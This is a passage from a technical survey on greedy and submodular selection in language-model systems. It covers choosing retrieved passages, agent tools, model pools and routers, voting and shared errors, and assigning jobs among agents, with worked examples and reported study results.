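Tu and colleagues tested the system on 56 questions from a 2024 retrieval contest. They used α-nDCG@10, which scores the facts in the top ten documents, giving less credit for repeated facts and more for facts near the top of the list. An ordinary relevance ranking scored 0.625. Training the ranking model to value coverage raised this to 0.656, and greedy selection raised it to 0.702. Most of the improvement came from facts appearing earlier in the list. The share of all facts that appeared anywhere in the ten documents rose only from 74.4% to 77.0%. A model that receives all ten documents may benefit little from finding the facts earlier.

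Making the matrix more accurate could raise the score more than improving the subquestions. When Tu and colleagues replaced the subquestions with the facts a good answer should contain, the score rose only to 0.718. When they also replaced the estimates in the matrix with reference labels of which document states which fact, it rose to 0.887.

They then gave the documents to Qwen2.5-7B and asked for an answer of about twelve sentences. This comparison used 54 of the 56 questions, because no selected document contained any of the facts for the other two.

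| | Estimated matrix | Reference matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the ten documents | 79.9% | 88.8% |
| Facts stated in the answer | 26.6% | 24.7% |
| Factual sentences supported by the documents they cite | 71.1% | 64.2% |

The documents covered many more facts with the reference matrix, but the answers contained no more of them. The difference in facts stated was not significant (p = 0.32), and no difference in answer quality remained significant after correcting for the five measures tested, so the lower figures in that column are not evidence that the estimated matrix is better. Tu and colleagues conclude only that retrieving many more facts does not necessarily produce a more complete answer.

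The reference matrix also contains errors, which may explain part of the result. A language model judged which documents state which facts, and human assessors agreed with only about 69% of its positive judgements. Greedy selection favours documents marked in the matrix as stating many facts, even if some of those marks are wrong. Because coverage is then measured with the same matrix, the 88.8% is probably too high.

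Greedy selection with the estimated matrix also did not clearly improve answers compared with taking the ten highest-ranked documents. Its answers contained slightly more of the facts on the contest questions, but fewer on a second collection of 50 questions. Over both collections, the difference was 0.3 percentage points.

Better use of the same documents did help. Tu and colleagues asked the model to identify which documents its first answer had neglected, then write a new answer that took them into account. After two such rounds, answers fully stated 42% of the most important facts, up from 34%. Asking for a longer first answer had no such effect.

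### Passages that are useful only together

Zhang and colleagues give the example question "Who was the vice-president of the president who signed the Voting Rights ..." Answering it takes two passages, one showing that Lyndon Johnson signed the act and another showing that Hubert Humphrey was Johnson's vice-president. For a model that can't supply either fact itself, each passage is useless without the other. The passages are therefore complements, and greedy selection can miss them for the same reason it misses the two coins in the exclusive-or example.

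Ranking by similarity to the question also fails, because passages about the signing resemble the question more than passages about Humphrey do. If at least five passages about the signing rank above all the passages about Humphrey, they fill all five places.

Zhang and colleagues' system, GeoRAG, has a language model write subquestions and uses them to decide which parts of the retrieved text matter most. It then aims to maximise a facility-location function that gives those parts more weight. A passage about Humphrey now raises the score by itself, because it covers a part of the question that no other passage covers. This proxy is submodular even though the passages' real value is not, which helps here because greedy selection can find each half of the pair separately. GeoRAG replaces the exact gains with a smoother approximation, so the 63% guarantee does not strictly apply to it. Averaged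 over six collections of questions, GeoRAG raised the share of exactly correct answers by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points over similarity ranking, depending on the search engine.

This works only if the language model can write useful subquestions before it has read anything. But the second search often depends on what the first one finds. For example, a program can't search for Johnson's vice-president until it knows that Johnson signed the act. Yun and Kim (2026), in *Beyond One-Shot Expansion*, therefore search in four rounds. After each round, a language model summarises what the search has found and writes queries for what is still missing. A greedy rule then picks ten passages by their relevance and how much they add to the coverage of all the queries.

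Yun and Kim measured how often the ten passages included everything needed to answer a MuSiQue question. They did so for 57.0% of questions with the full system, 54.6% without the greedy coverage rule, and 36.5% with only one round of search. On these questions, finding the connecting passages mattered far more than choosing well among the passages already found.

Searching in rounds is an adaptive policy, like a doctor choosing each test after seeing the last result. But the value of the passages is not adaptive submodular, because reading that Johnson signed the act makes a passage about his vice-president more valuable.

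*SpectRAG* (Sahinoglu, Kazangirler and colleagues, 2026) rewards linked passages directly. It links passages that mention the same people or organisations, cite one another, share a section heading, or are related in one of three other ways. Its stated objective adds relevance, coverage and a reward for connections among the chosen passages, then subtracts a penalty for overlap. If that reward counts links between chosen passages, it is supermodular, like a bonus for including both a claim and its rebuttal, so the usual guarantee does not apply.

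The selector they implemented avoids this problem. It starts from the 20 passages that an initial search ranks highest and follows links from them to find further candidates. It then gives each candidate a bonus based on how closely it is connected to those 20. The bonus does not depend on which passages the selector has already chosen, so it can't create increasing returns. However, two passages closely connected to each other but far from the starting 20 receive only a small bonus.

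On 2,556 questions about news articles, SpectRAG found 91.8% of the evidence, compared with 69.5% for ordinary similarity search. Part of this difference arose because the systems passed on different amounts of text. Within the top five documents, SpectRAG found 64.7% and similarity search found 62.4%. The share of exactly correct answers rose only from 67.8% with similarity search to 71.2% with SpectRAG. Sahinoglu and colleagues suggest that this improvement was small because the answers were short and a model could often work them out from part of the evidence.

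### When more text makes answers worse

Some questions in that test had no answer in the documents, and the model was supposed to say so. It did this 89.7% of the time with similarity search and 83.1% of the time with SpectRAG. Sahinoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to SpectRAG's broader search, which supplies related passages even when none of them contains the answer.

Extra passages can also make a model get questions wrong that it would otherwise get right. When Meng, Liu and colleagues (*From Ranking to Selection*, 2025) increased the number of passages from two to eight, recall rose by up to 13% on HotpotQA and 53% on MuSiQue. But F1 peaked at five passages on HotpotQA and three on MuSiQue, then fell sharply.

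The coverage score is monotone, but the quality of the model's answer is not, because adding a passage can make the answer worse without lowering the score. A greedy program that maximises coverage will keep adding passages until it runs out of budget or finds nothing new. The budget therefore has to reflect how much text the model uses well, which may be much less than fits in its context.

One remedy is to try several limits on the number of passages, using sample questions, and keep the best. Meng and colleagues did this for the ranking methods they tested and found that five passages worked best for most of them. But the right number also varies from question to question, so they trained a language model to pick passages one at a time, taking its earlier picks into account, and to stop when it has enough. Its average F1 was 8.1% higher than strong ranking methods achieved. The training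 examples listed which passages were needed to answer each question, so the model could learn when passages complement each other as well as when they overlap. However, this approach has no guarantee like the one for greedy selection.

Varied text may be harder for a language model to use, even when there is no more of it. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, each answer drew on ten documents of at most 250 words, whichever matrix was used to choose them. Tu and colleagues suggest that documents chosen to cover more facts have less in common, so an answer of fixed length has to jump between unrelated points instead of developing a few. Their experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, some overlap between documents helps the model, even though overlap adds nothing to the value of a coverage function.

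### The same passages in a different order

A set function gives each set of passages a single value, but a prompt puts the passages in some order. Tu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's performance can depend on where in a long context the information appears. Suppose a model finds a key fact when the passage containing it comes first of ten, but overlooks it when that passage comes fifth. The same ten passages then lead to a right answer in some orders and a wrong one in others, but any set function gives all these orders the same value.

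A set function can represent complements and harmful extra text, but not the effect of passage order. Averaging the model's accuracy over all orders would give each set a single value, but it would not show which order to use, and ten passages have about 3.6 million orders. A system can choose the passages first and then arrange them, as SpectRAG does by grouping them by source document. Sahinoglu and colleagues still list sensitivity to order among the reasons why finding more evidence may not lead to better answers.

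Greedy selection orders passages by gain, largest first, and α-nDCG scores that order higher. But the 63% guarantee applies only to the value of the final set, so it is no reason to think a language model will read the passages best in that order.

### Choosing tools for an agent

A language model can also act as an agent by calling tools, such as programs that search a calendar or issue a refund. The model usually has to read a tool's description before using it, so these descriptions take up space that could otherwise hold documents. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from the AI company Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. It also reports that showing a model 100 items almost guarantees that the right ones are included, but lowers accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points.

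Several recent systems choose tools by what each adds to the others. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects skills, which are reusable packages of specialised capabilities, from public marketplaces. It breaks a user's request into separate requirements and lists what each candidate skill can do. It then discards overlapping skills until each remaining one provides something different, and reports any requirement that no skill meets. Its goal is close to maximising a coverage function over the requirements.

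*Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) uses marginal gains explicitly. It learns a score for whole sets of tools and ranks the tools by repeatedly adding the one that raises the score most. The score includes a term for each pair of tools, so it can reward combinations but may not be submodular. The method picks its first tool without considering any partner, so it could again miss a pair of tools that are useful only together.

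Such pairs are common among tools, because one often needs another's output. A refund tool may require an order number that only an order-lookup tool can supply. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) describes a method that splits a request into steps and picks one tool for each, assuming that no step needs another's output. This assumption allows the tool for each step to be chosen separately, but the refund request would violate it.

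Overlap can also mislead a method that scores tools one at a time. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) scores each tool by how much less likely an agent's recorded output becomes without it, then keeps the highest-scoring tools. If an agent has two equivalent calendar tools, removing either one makes no difference, so both score zero and the method may discard both. The paper proves that the loss from choosing tools this way is small if a tool's contribution does not change sharply as others are removed. Developers can check this condition for a pair of tools with four evaluations.

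*SKILL0* (2026) chooses skills by how much they improve accuracy. It assumes approximate submodularity, meaning that for some α in (0, 1], a skill's gain when added to a set is at least α times its gain when added to any larger set containing that set. Greedy selection then has the same guarantee as for a submodularity ratio of α.

Measurements on a related choice, which components to give an agent, suggest that such an assumption can fail. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components on 100 tasks. In 183 of 325 comparisons, a component added more to a larger set than to a subset of it, which violates submodularity. The comparisons reuse the same 32 measurements, and the study does not claim that this share differs from chance. The median submodularity ratio was 0.52, but a guarantee would depend on the smallest ratio. In 18 of the 20 largest violations,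 the component made the agent worse when added to the smaller set and better when added to the larger one. If an agent's skills behaved like this, no positive α would satisfy the assumption in *SKILL0*, and greedy selection could reject a skill that the best set needs.

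## Choosing which language models to keep and call

A company that answers questions with language models can choose from hundreds of them. Testing, hosting and updating each one takes work, so the company may keep only a few. It then needs a router, a program that decides which of these models should answer each question.

Submodular optimisation is well suited to choosing which models to keep in a pool. If a pool's value is the chance that at least one of its members answers a question correctly, then that value is a coverage function, in which each model covers the questions it answers correctly. Adding models therefore has diminishing returns, however strongly their errors are correlated.

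Suppose there are ten questions. Model A gets questions 1 to 7 right, B gets 1 to 6, and C gets only 8 to 10. The two most accurate models, A and B, cover seven questions, while A and C cover all ten. But the company gets ten right answers from A and C only if it calls A for questions 1 to 7 and C for the rest. The oracle gap, which is a pool's coverage minus the accuracy of its best member, is 30 percentage points for A and C.

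### Voting has neither property

Instead of picking one model, the company could ask all of them and take a majority vote. Suppose each question has two possible answers and each model is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. If a coin toss settles ties, the results are as follows.

| Number of models | At least one is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.600 |
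| 3 | 0.936 | 0.648 |

Adding a model to a pool of one does not improve voting accuracy, because a coin toss settles any disagreement between the two. Adding the same model to a pool of two raises accuracy by 0.048. Its gain is larger in the larger pool, so voting accuracy is not submodular.

The vote's accuracy is not monotone either. If two such models join one that is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls to 79.2%, because the two correct the strong model's mistakes in 3.6% of cases but overturn its correct answers in 14.4%. Coverage, however, rises to 98.4%.

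Weighting the votes by accuracy solves the second problem, since with the best weights the strong model's vote outweighs the other two combined. But three equally good models get equal weights, so the increasing returns remain.

Greedy selection can therefore stall when it picks models for a vote, because adding a second model shows no gain in accuracy. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) picks models whose answers another model will combine. It avoids stalling by measuring each candidate's gain within a pool of the final size. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) picks the models whose answers together give the most information about the right answer. A second model that is right 60% of the time adds information even when it doesn't make the vote more accurate.

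The same paper proves that if models err independently, the best pool consists of the most accurate models. The usual proof that information has diminishing returns also assumes independent errors, as it does for medical tests. So the 63% guarantee is certain to hold only when choosing the most accurate models would work just as well.

### How much of the gap a router recovers

A large oracle gap does not mean that a router can do much better than the best single model. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate three quantities:

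- The oracle gap is the gain from always knowing which model is right.
- The signal-restricted gain is what the best possible router could achieve with only the information available before any model answers, such as the question's text.
- The realised gain is what a particular trained router achieves on new questions. It can be negative.

Suppose two models each get half of all questions right, and never the same ones, so the oracle gap is 50 points. If one model gets every physics question right and the other gets every law question right, a router can recover the whole gap by identifying each question's subject. If the pattern has nothing to do with the question's text, no router can do better than choosing at random. A trained router that gains nothing doesn't show that there is no pattern in the text, because it may have failed to learn one that exists.

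Shihab and colleagues measured the oracle gap and the realised gain for eight small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) from six families. They used 200 to 300 questions from each of four benchmarks: school science (ARC-Challenge), plausible continuations of a text (HellaSwag), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and exams in 57 subjects (MMLU). The best router was a language model fine-tuned to predict which of the eight would answer correctly.

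| Benchmark | Best single model | Best router | At least one model right | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7.6% |

The oracle gap was 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the router's gains amounted to only three to eight questions per benchmark. Shihab and colleagues calculated confidence intervals that account for choosing the best model and the best policy after seeing the results. The interval for the oracle gap stayed above zero on every benchmark. For the best of eleven policies, including three routers, the interval for the gain started at zero on every benchmark and extended to between 12 and 21 points. The sample is therefore too small to show that routing helped or to rule out a large benefit. Most of the other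 routers were adaptations of published methods to a common format, so the results may not carry over to the original systems.

The same study tested greedy selection of pools in 1,120 trials with different benchmarks, pool sizes and samples of questions. It fixed one model as the default and added others to cover the default's mistakes. On the questions used for selection, greedy pools reached 99.7% of the best possible coverage on average, and never less than 84.9%. In two sevenths of the trials, greedy selection was certain to find the best pool because it added either one model or all seven. Without those trials, the average is about 99.6%.

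On new questions, the greedy pools were mostly no better than random ones. With two models added to the default, greedy selection beat 78% of random pools on ARC-Challenge, 74% on MMLU, 57% on GSM8K and 50% on HellaSwag. Its average coverage was within the normal range for random pools on all four benchmarks. Seven candidates form only 21 pairs, and many of these were almost equally good. A longer list of candidates with more near-duplicates might give greedy selection a larger advantage.

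Better coverage did not reliably improve the answers either. When Shihab and colleagues asked every model in the greedy pool and took the most confident answer, accuracy was 6 points higher than with the default model alone on HellaSwag, but 11 points lower on GSM8K.

### The routing plateau

Routers also recover little of the gap in larger comparisons. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on a pool of 20 small models and a pool of 13 flagship models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

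| Pool | Best single model | Best router | Best model for each dataset | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small models | 68.0 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 91.6 |
| 13 flagship models | 66.0 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 85.7 |

The best routers recovered about 17% of the gap for the small models and 13% for the flagships. They did slightly worse than a rule that always uses the best model for the dataset a question comes from. Li and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn to distinguish broad types of question, such as mathematics and code. When at most three of the 20 small models answered a question correctly, two leading routers picked one of those models only about 24% of the time.

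*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the best were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. On average, the top five were within 0.22 points of one another. One of these was a simple method that finds the most similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them.

Leading routers could choose different models for up to 70% of questions and still have almost the same accuracy, because they were right about equally often on the questions where their choices differed. Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn which models are strong in general but can't predict which one will succeed on a particular hard question. Questions that few models could answer made up 8.5% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap.

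Lu and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger network to read them and fine-tuned that network, but accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average. The routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle. The simple similarity method did just as well as the fine-tuned routers when given the same extra data.

Routing may be more useful for saving money. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best router matched GPT-5's average accuracy at 31.7% lower cost by sending some questions to cheaper models. Saving money this way only requires identifying when a cheaper model is good enough, not finding the one model that can solve a hard problem.

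### Lucky guesses

Some of the oracle gap comes from lucky guesses, which no router could predict. If eight models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one is right 90% of the time. TinyLlama, one of the eight models in Shihab and colleagues' pool, scored 24% on ARC-Challenge, about what guessing would achieve. On MMLU, it correctly answered about 29% of the questions that the best model got wrong, little better than chance. These answers count towards the pool's coverage, but they don't suggest that TinyLlama has any ability the best model lacks.

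Guessing cannot explain the whole gap, because it was still 20 points on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, which are hard to guess.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and measured how often all the models in a pool fail on the same question. This rate limits the accuracy of any method that selects one of the models' answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was close to zero when the models chose from a list of options, but clearly above zero when they had to write their own answers. The near-zero rate is weak evidence that any of the models knew the answer, because 67 random guessers would all miss a four-option question less than once in 200 million tries. The paper nevertheless treats the multiple-choice gap as disagreement that a router could in principle resolve.

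A model's answer may also vary between runs, so a single success can be luck. Lu and colleagues checked for this by asking each model ten times and scoring its majority answer. Coverage fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so this kind of luck explains little of the gap on that benchmark. The check cannot detect a model that consistently picks the right option for a bad reason.

### Models make the same mistakes

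Pools also cover less than the accuracy of their members suggests, because the members tend to fail on the same questions. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two models, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 4.2% of the time, and the pair's coverage (the chance that at least one is right) falls from 99% to 95.8%.

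A common remedy is to combine models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to tell true claims from false ones. With one kind of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 for pairs of models within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether it crossed families. A developer may therefore gain more by choosing a more accurate second model than by choosing one from another company.

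Accurate models may also overlap more in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. With four options, two models that erred at random would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. The models studied agreed more often than that, especially when both were accurate or when they had the same developer or architecture. One closely related pair agreed 97% of the time.

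Correlations between pairs can still understate how often all the models in a larger pool fail together. On open-ended questions, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied.

Shared mistakes are particularly bad for voting, because the wrong votes go to the same answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Voting also did worse than the best single model on all four benchmarks in Shihab and colleagues' experiment. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a panel of nine language-model judges provided only about two votes' worth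 of independent information.

### Many answers from one model

The items in a pool can also be repeated answers from one model, since most models can produce a different answer each time. Adding answers again increases coverage with diminishing returns. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 20% chance of being right, ten attempts include at least one right answer 89% of the time.

How much of this coverage is usable depends on whether anything can recognise the right answer. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, so nearly all of the coverage is usable there. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of giving the right answer and a 30% chance of giving one wrong answer. As the number of attempts grows, coverage approaches 100%, but the most common answer is almost certain to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency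 Backfires* (2026) found that this kind of voting did harm on most of the hard science problems in its tests of small models.

One could instead choose the number of attempts separately for each problem, from 1 to 64. With perfect hindsight, this would have raised accuracy over a single attempt by 14 points for one model and 17 for another. But the study used the same answers to choose the number and to score the result, so lucky runs inflate these gains. It estimates the real potential gain at 10 to 12 points for the first model and 11 to 14 for the second.

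An imperfect checker limits accuracy even when coverage is high. Suppose only 1% of attempts at a problem are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. With 500 attempts, at least one is right 99% of the time, but only about 17% of the accepted answers are right, and more attempts don't change that share.

If the checker is another language model, it may share the mistake. When Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' written verdicts, a pair of models both accepted about 13% of the false claims. Asking about a claim and its opposite can reveal some of these errors without an answer key. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. But if two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, this test can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

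*OrchSLM* (Zhang and Yao, 2026) had seven small models each answer every question several times, then used a rule to select a final answer. Coverage kept rising as the pool grew, but the accuracy of the selected answer typically peaked at three or four models. Further models sometimes added a right answer, but they also gave more support to wrong ones. Accuracy is therefore not monotone, even though the coverage objective that stands in for it is. Similarly, extra passages can improve a search score and make the answer worse.

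On competition mathematics (MATH-500), at least one model was right on 85.4% of questions, and the best selection rule got 79.4% right. On GPQA, the figures were 78.5% and 43.3%. The larger gap on GPQA does not necessarily leave more room for a better rule, because at least one of seven independent random guessers would be right on about 87% of questions with four options.

Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, points out that an oracle gap based on one recorded answer per model mixes the gain from choosing the right model with the gain from calling several. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem. At least one of their two recorded answers is right 75% of the time, but a router that must commit to one model can't do better than 50%. Gaining the other 25 percentage points requires calling both models and being able to tell which answer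 is right.

Chen measured this extra gain on MATH-500, using 30 answers per problem from each of three models. Two of the models were strong reasoning models with an accuracy of 96.1%. The gain was far below the 3.5 points found in a companion study. The two studies used different models, pool sizes and procedures, so the strength of the models may not be the only reason.

### When one model's output feeds another

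One model often works on what another has written, so the best model for one step can depend on the model chosen for the other. Coverage does not account for this because it treats the models as working separately. *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (Atalar, Zhang and Joe-Wong, 2025) gives an example from medical diagnosis. When models read the full patient report, a specialised medical model was the most accurate, at 42%, and a Llama model reached 41%. When another model summarised the report first, the Llama model rose to 43% and the medical model fell to 38%. The differences are small, but a fixed score for each model could not represent the change in ranking.

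*Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies a router that calls one model and, if the user isn't satisfied, calls another, which can read the earlier attempt. Over many conversations, the router learns which model tends to work best at each point. Lu and colleagues suggest that ordinary routers could similarly look at the start of a model's answer before committing to it.

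Poon and colleagues found that models called later often did better when they were given earlier attempts. An earlier call can therefore make a later one more valuable, so the value of the calls may not be adaptive submodular. Their router picks the best model for the current step without planning ahead, and its guarantee compares it only with the best choice at each step, not with the best sequence of calls.

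### Adding up individual strength

A simpler approach is to score each model separately and pick the set with the highest total score that fits the budget. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams of at least two agents. It sorts the available models into tiers using a public leaderboard and gives each tier a weight. The lowest tier has a weight of 1, and each higher tier's weight is large enough that one of its models outweighs any affordable combination of lower-tier models. An exact solver then finds the team with the largest total weight.

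Suppose the budget is 10, a strong model costs 5 and a weak one costs 2. The budget would buy five weak models, so the strong model gets a weight of 6. The solver buys two copies of the strong model, for a total weight of 12. This objective is modular, so the second copy counts as much as the first. Under a coverage objective, the second copy would add nothing if it always gave the same answers as the first, while a weaker model with different strengths might add a lot.

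Yang and colleagues justify putting strength first by citing evidence that one strong model often beats a group of weaker ones on hard reasoning problems. This fits the voting example, where two weaker models lowered the accuracy of a strong one. A second copy of a model may also be useful in their system because the agents can have different roles, such as writing an answer and criticising it. They report accuracy comparable to that of three existing systems at up to 86% lower cost. But they tested the method with only two models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 nano, so it is unclear how much it would lose by ignoring overlap when choosing from a longer list.

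## Dividing tasks among several agents

A manager dividing a fixed set of jobs between two workers only has to decide who does each one. Suppose each worker's results improve less with every additional job, perhaps because the jobs overlap or the worker runs short of time. Each worker then has a monotone submodular value function, and the aim is to maximise the sum of the workers' values, which economists call total welfare. Websites face the same problem when they assign page views to advertisers.

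Dividing jobs among workers becomes a selection problem when the options are pairings of a job with a worker, such as "Ann does job 1". Each division chooses at most one pairing per job, a constraint called a partition matroid. The total value is submodular in the chosen pairings because giving Ann another job changes only her own value, and raises it by less the more jobs she already has.

Greedy selection therefore guarantees at least half of the best total. In 2006, Benny Lehmann, Daniel Lehmann and Noam Nisan showed that this holds even if the jobs arrive in an arbitrary order and each goes to the worker who gains the most from it. The usual proof still works because it compares the greedy choice for each job with the choice for the same job in the best plan, regardless of the order of the jobs.

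In 2008, Jan Vondrák showed that continuous greedy raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e. The algorithm produces a probability for each pairing of job and worker, which can be rounded simply by assigning each job to a worker drawn at random with those probabilities. This rounding loses no value on average, because each worker's value depends only on that worker's own jobs, which the draws assign independently.

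### Three jobs and two workers

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example that shows how much the order can matter. The table gives the value of each set of jobs to each worker.

| Jobs | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 7 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 11 |
| 1 and 2 | 15.2 | 17 |
| 1 and 3 | 20.2 | 16 |
| 2 and 3 | 20.2 | 16 |
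| 1, 2 and 3 | 25.3 | 21 |

The best division gives jobs 2 and 3 to Ann and job 1 to Ben, for a total of 30.2. The greedy algorithm finds this division if it considers the jobs in the order 2, 1, 3. It first gives job 2 to Ann. Job 1 would then add only 5.1 for her, so the algorithm gives job 1 to Ben and then job 3 to Ann.

In the order 1, 2, 3, Ann gets job 1 because she values it at 10.1 and Ben values it at 10. Ben then gets job 2 and Ann gets job 3, for a total of 27.2. In the other four orders, Ann gets jobs 1 and 2 and Ben gets job 3, for a total of 26.2.

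Knowing all the jobs in advance does not help ordinary greedy selection. It makes the most valuable pairing first, assigning job 3 to Ben for a value of 11, and this choice leads to the lowest of the three totals.

### Jobs that arrive one at a time

A website has to assign each page view before it knows who will visit next. The greedy algorithm can do this because it needs no information about future visits, and it guarantees at least half the value of the best division chosen with hindsight.

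Suppose Ann can do either of two jobs, but not both, while Ben can do only job 1. Each completed job is worth 1. If job 1 arrives first, greedy may give it to Ann, leaving nobody to do job 2 and a total of 1 instead of 2. Tossing a coin for job 1 would raise the average to 1.5, but randomness helps less on some longer sequences. Michael Kapralov, Ian Post and Jan Vondrák proved in 2012 that no efficient method, randomised or not, can guarantee more than half of the best possible total when an adversary picks the jobs and their order. This holds even for coverage functions, assuming that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems.

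In practice, jobs don't usually arrive in the worst possible order. In *Online Submodular Welfare Maximization*, Korula, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam (2017) studied the case where the adversary picks the jobs but they arrive in random order. They proved that greedy then achieves at least 0.5052 of the best total on average. Giving a job to the wrong agent can reduce what later jobs add, but a random order limits the damage by spreading this loss evenly over them. The best earlier guarantee was 1/2 + 1/n for n jobs, which is barely above 1/2 when n is large. Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2019) gave a simpler proof in *Online submodular maximization* and improved the guarantee to 0.5096.

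Coverage functions allow a slightly better guarantee because they have a further property, which Korula and colleagues call second-order supermodularity. As the set grows, adding another item lowers a candidate item's gain by less. For example, if a new document repeats some facts from a candidate document, it lowers the candidate's gain only by the shared facts that were not already in the folder. For functions with this property, Korula and colleagues proved a guarantee of 0.5104, and *Beating One Half for Online Bipartite Matching with Reusable Resources* (Bei, Tang and Wu, 2026) raised it to about 0.512.

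These are lower bounds, and greedy may do much better. In the three-job example it averages 27.0 over the six orders, or 90% of the best total.

Sometimes the chooser can supply the randomness. Bei and colleagues study resources that become free again after use, such as rental cars. A rule called Ranking ranks the cars randomly, then gives each request to the highest-ranked car that is free and suitable. This gives the same result as going through the cars in that order and assigning each one as many of the remaining requests as it can serve. Ranking is therefore greedy selection for a coverage function, choosing one schedule for each car in random order. It guarantees about 51% of the largest possible number of rentals, even if the requests arrive in the worst order.

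### Copying a job or moving it

Korula and colleagues also proposed a conjecture that would have raised greedy's guarantee in random order to 0.567. It compares two ways of changing a sequence of jobs:

- Moving a job takes it out of its place and puts it at the end.
- Copying a job leaves it in place and adds a duplicate at the end. The duplicate is worth nothing to the agent who has the original.

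In both cases, the measure is how much greedy gains from the last job, summed over every job in the sequence and averaged over all orders. The conjecture was that copying a job to the end never gives a larger figure than moving it there. This seems plausible because a duplicate arrives after the agents have received every job, including the original.

The three-job table is a counterexample. Moving gives 5.1 for job 1, 5.1 for job 2 and 10.1 for job 3 in every order, a total of 20.3. Copying gives 24.1 for the order 1, 2, 3, 18.1 for the order 2, 1, 3, and 20.1 for each of the other four orders. The average for copying is 20.43, slightly more than the 20.3 for moving.

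The problem appears with job 1 in the order 1, 2, 3. If job 1 stays in place, Ann takes it and Ben takes job 2. A duplicate of job 1 is then worth the full 10 to Ben, who holds only job 2. If job 1 moves to the end, Ann takes job 2, Ben takes job 3, and job 1 then adds only 5.1. The original can therefore change who gets the other jobs and so make the duplicate more valuable.

Luong and Mirrokni (2026) write in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* that experts had tried for a decade to prove the conjecture. The researchers gave a version of Google's Gemini the paper and asked it to find and solve an open question. According to Woodruff and colleagues, the model built the table and worked through all six orders without further help, and people then checked the arithmetic. Two of the three researchers who had proposed the conjecture wrote up the refutation.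 The refutation rules out one way of proving 0.567, but greedy may still achieve that figure or more.

### Agents that see only some earlier choices

Robots often have to decide for themselves which area to search or which target to follow. Each robot's possible actions form one group, and the robot picks one action from its group. If the robots choose in turn and each knows all the earlier choices, this is again greedy selection under a partition matroid, which guarantees at least half the optimal value.

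Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, studied robots that each know only some of the earlier choices. If they know none of them, n robots guarantee only 1/n of the best total. Suppose each of ten robots can go either to one shared target or to a target of its own, and all the targets are worth the same. The robots may all go to the shared target and achieve a tenth of the best total. They can't do worse than a tenth, because each robot's choice alone is worth at least as much as its part in the best plan, and the largest of those ten parts is worth at least a tenth of the whole.

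For cases in between, Gharesifard and Smith look for the largest group in which every robot sees all the earlier choices within the group. If w of the n robots are in that group, the guarantee is 1/(n − w + 2). For example, if the group contains eight of ten robots, the guarantee is a quarter, even if the other two see nothing.

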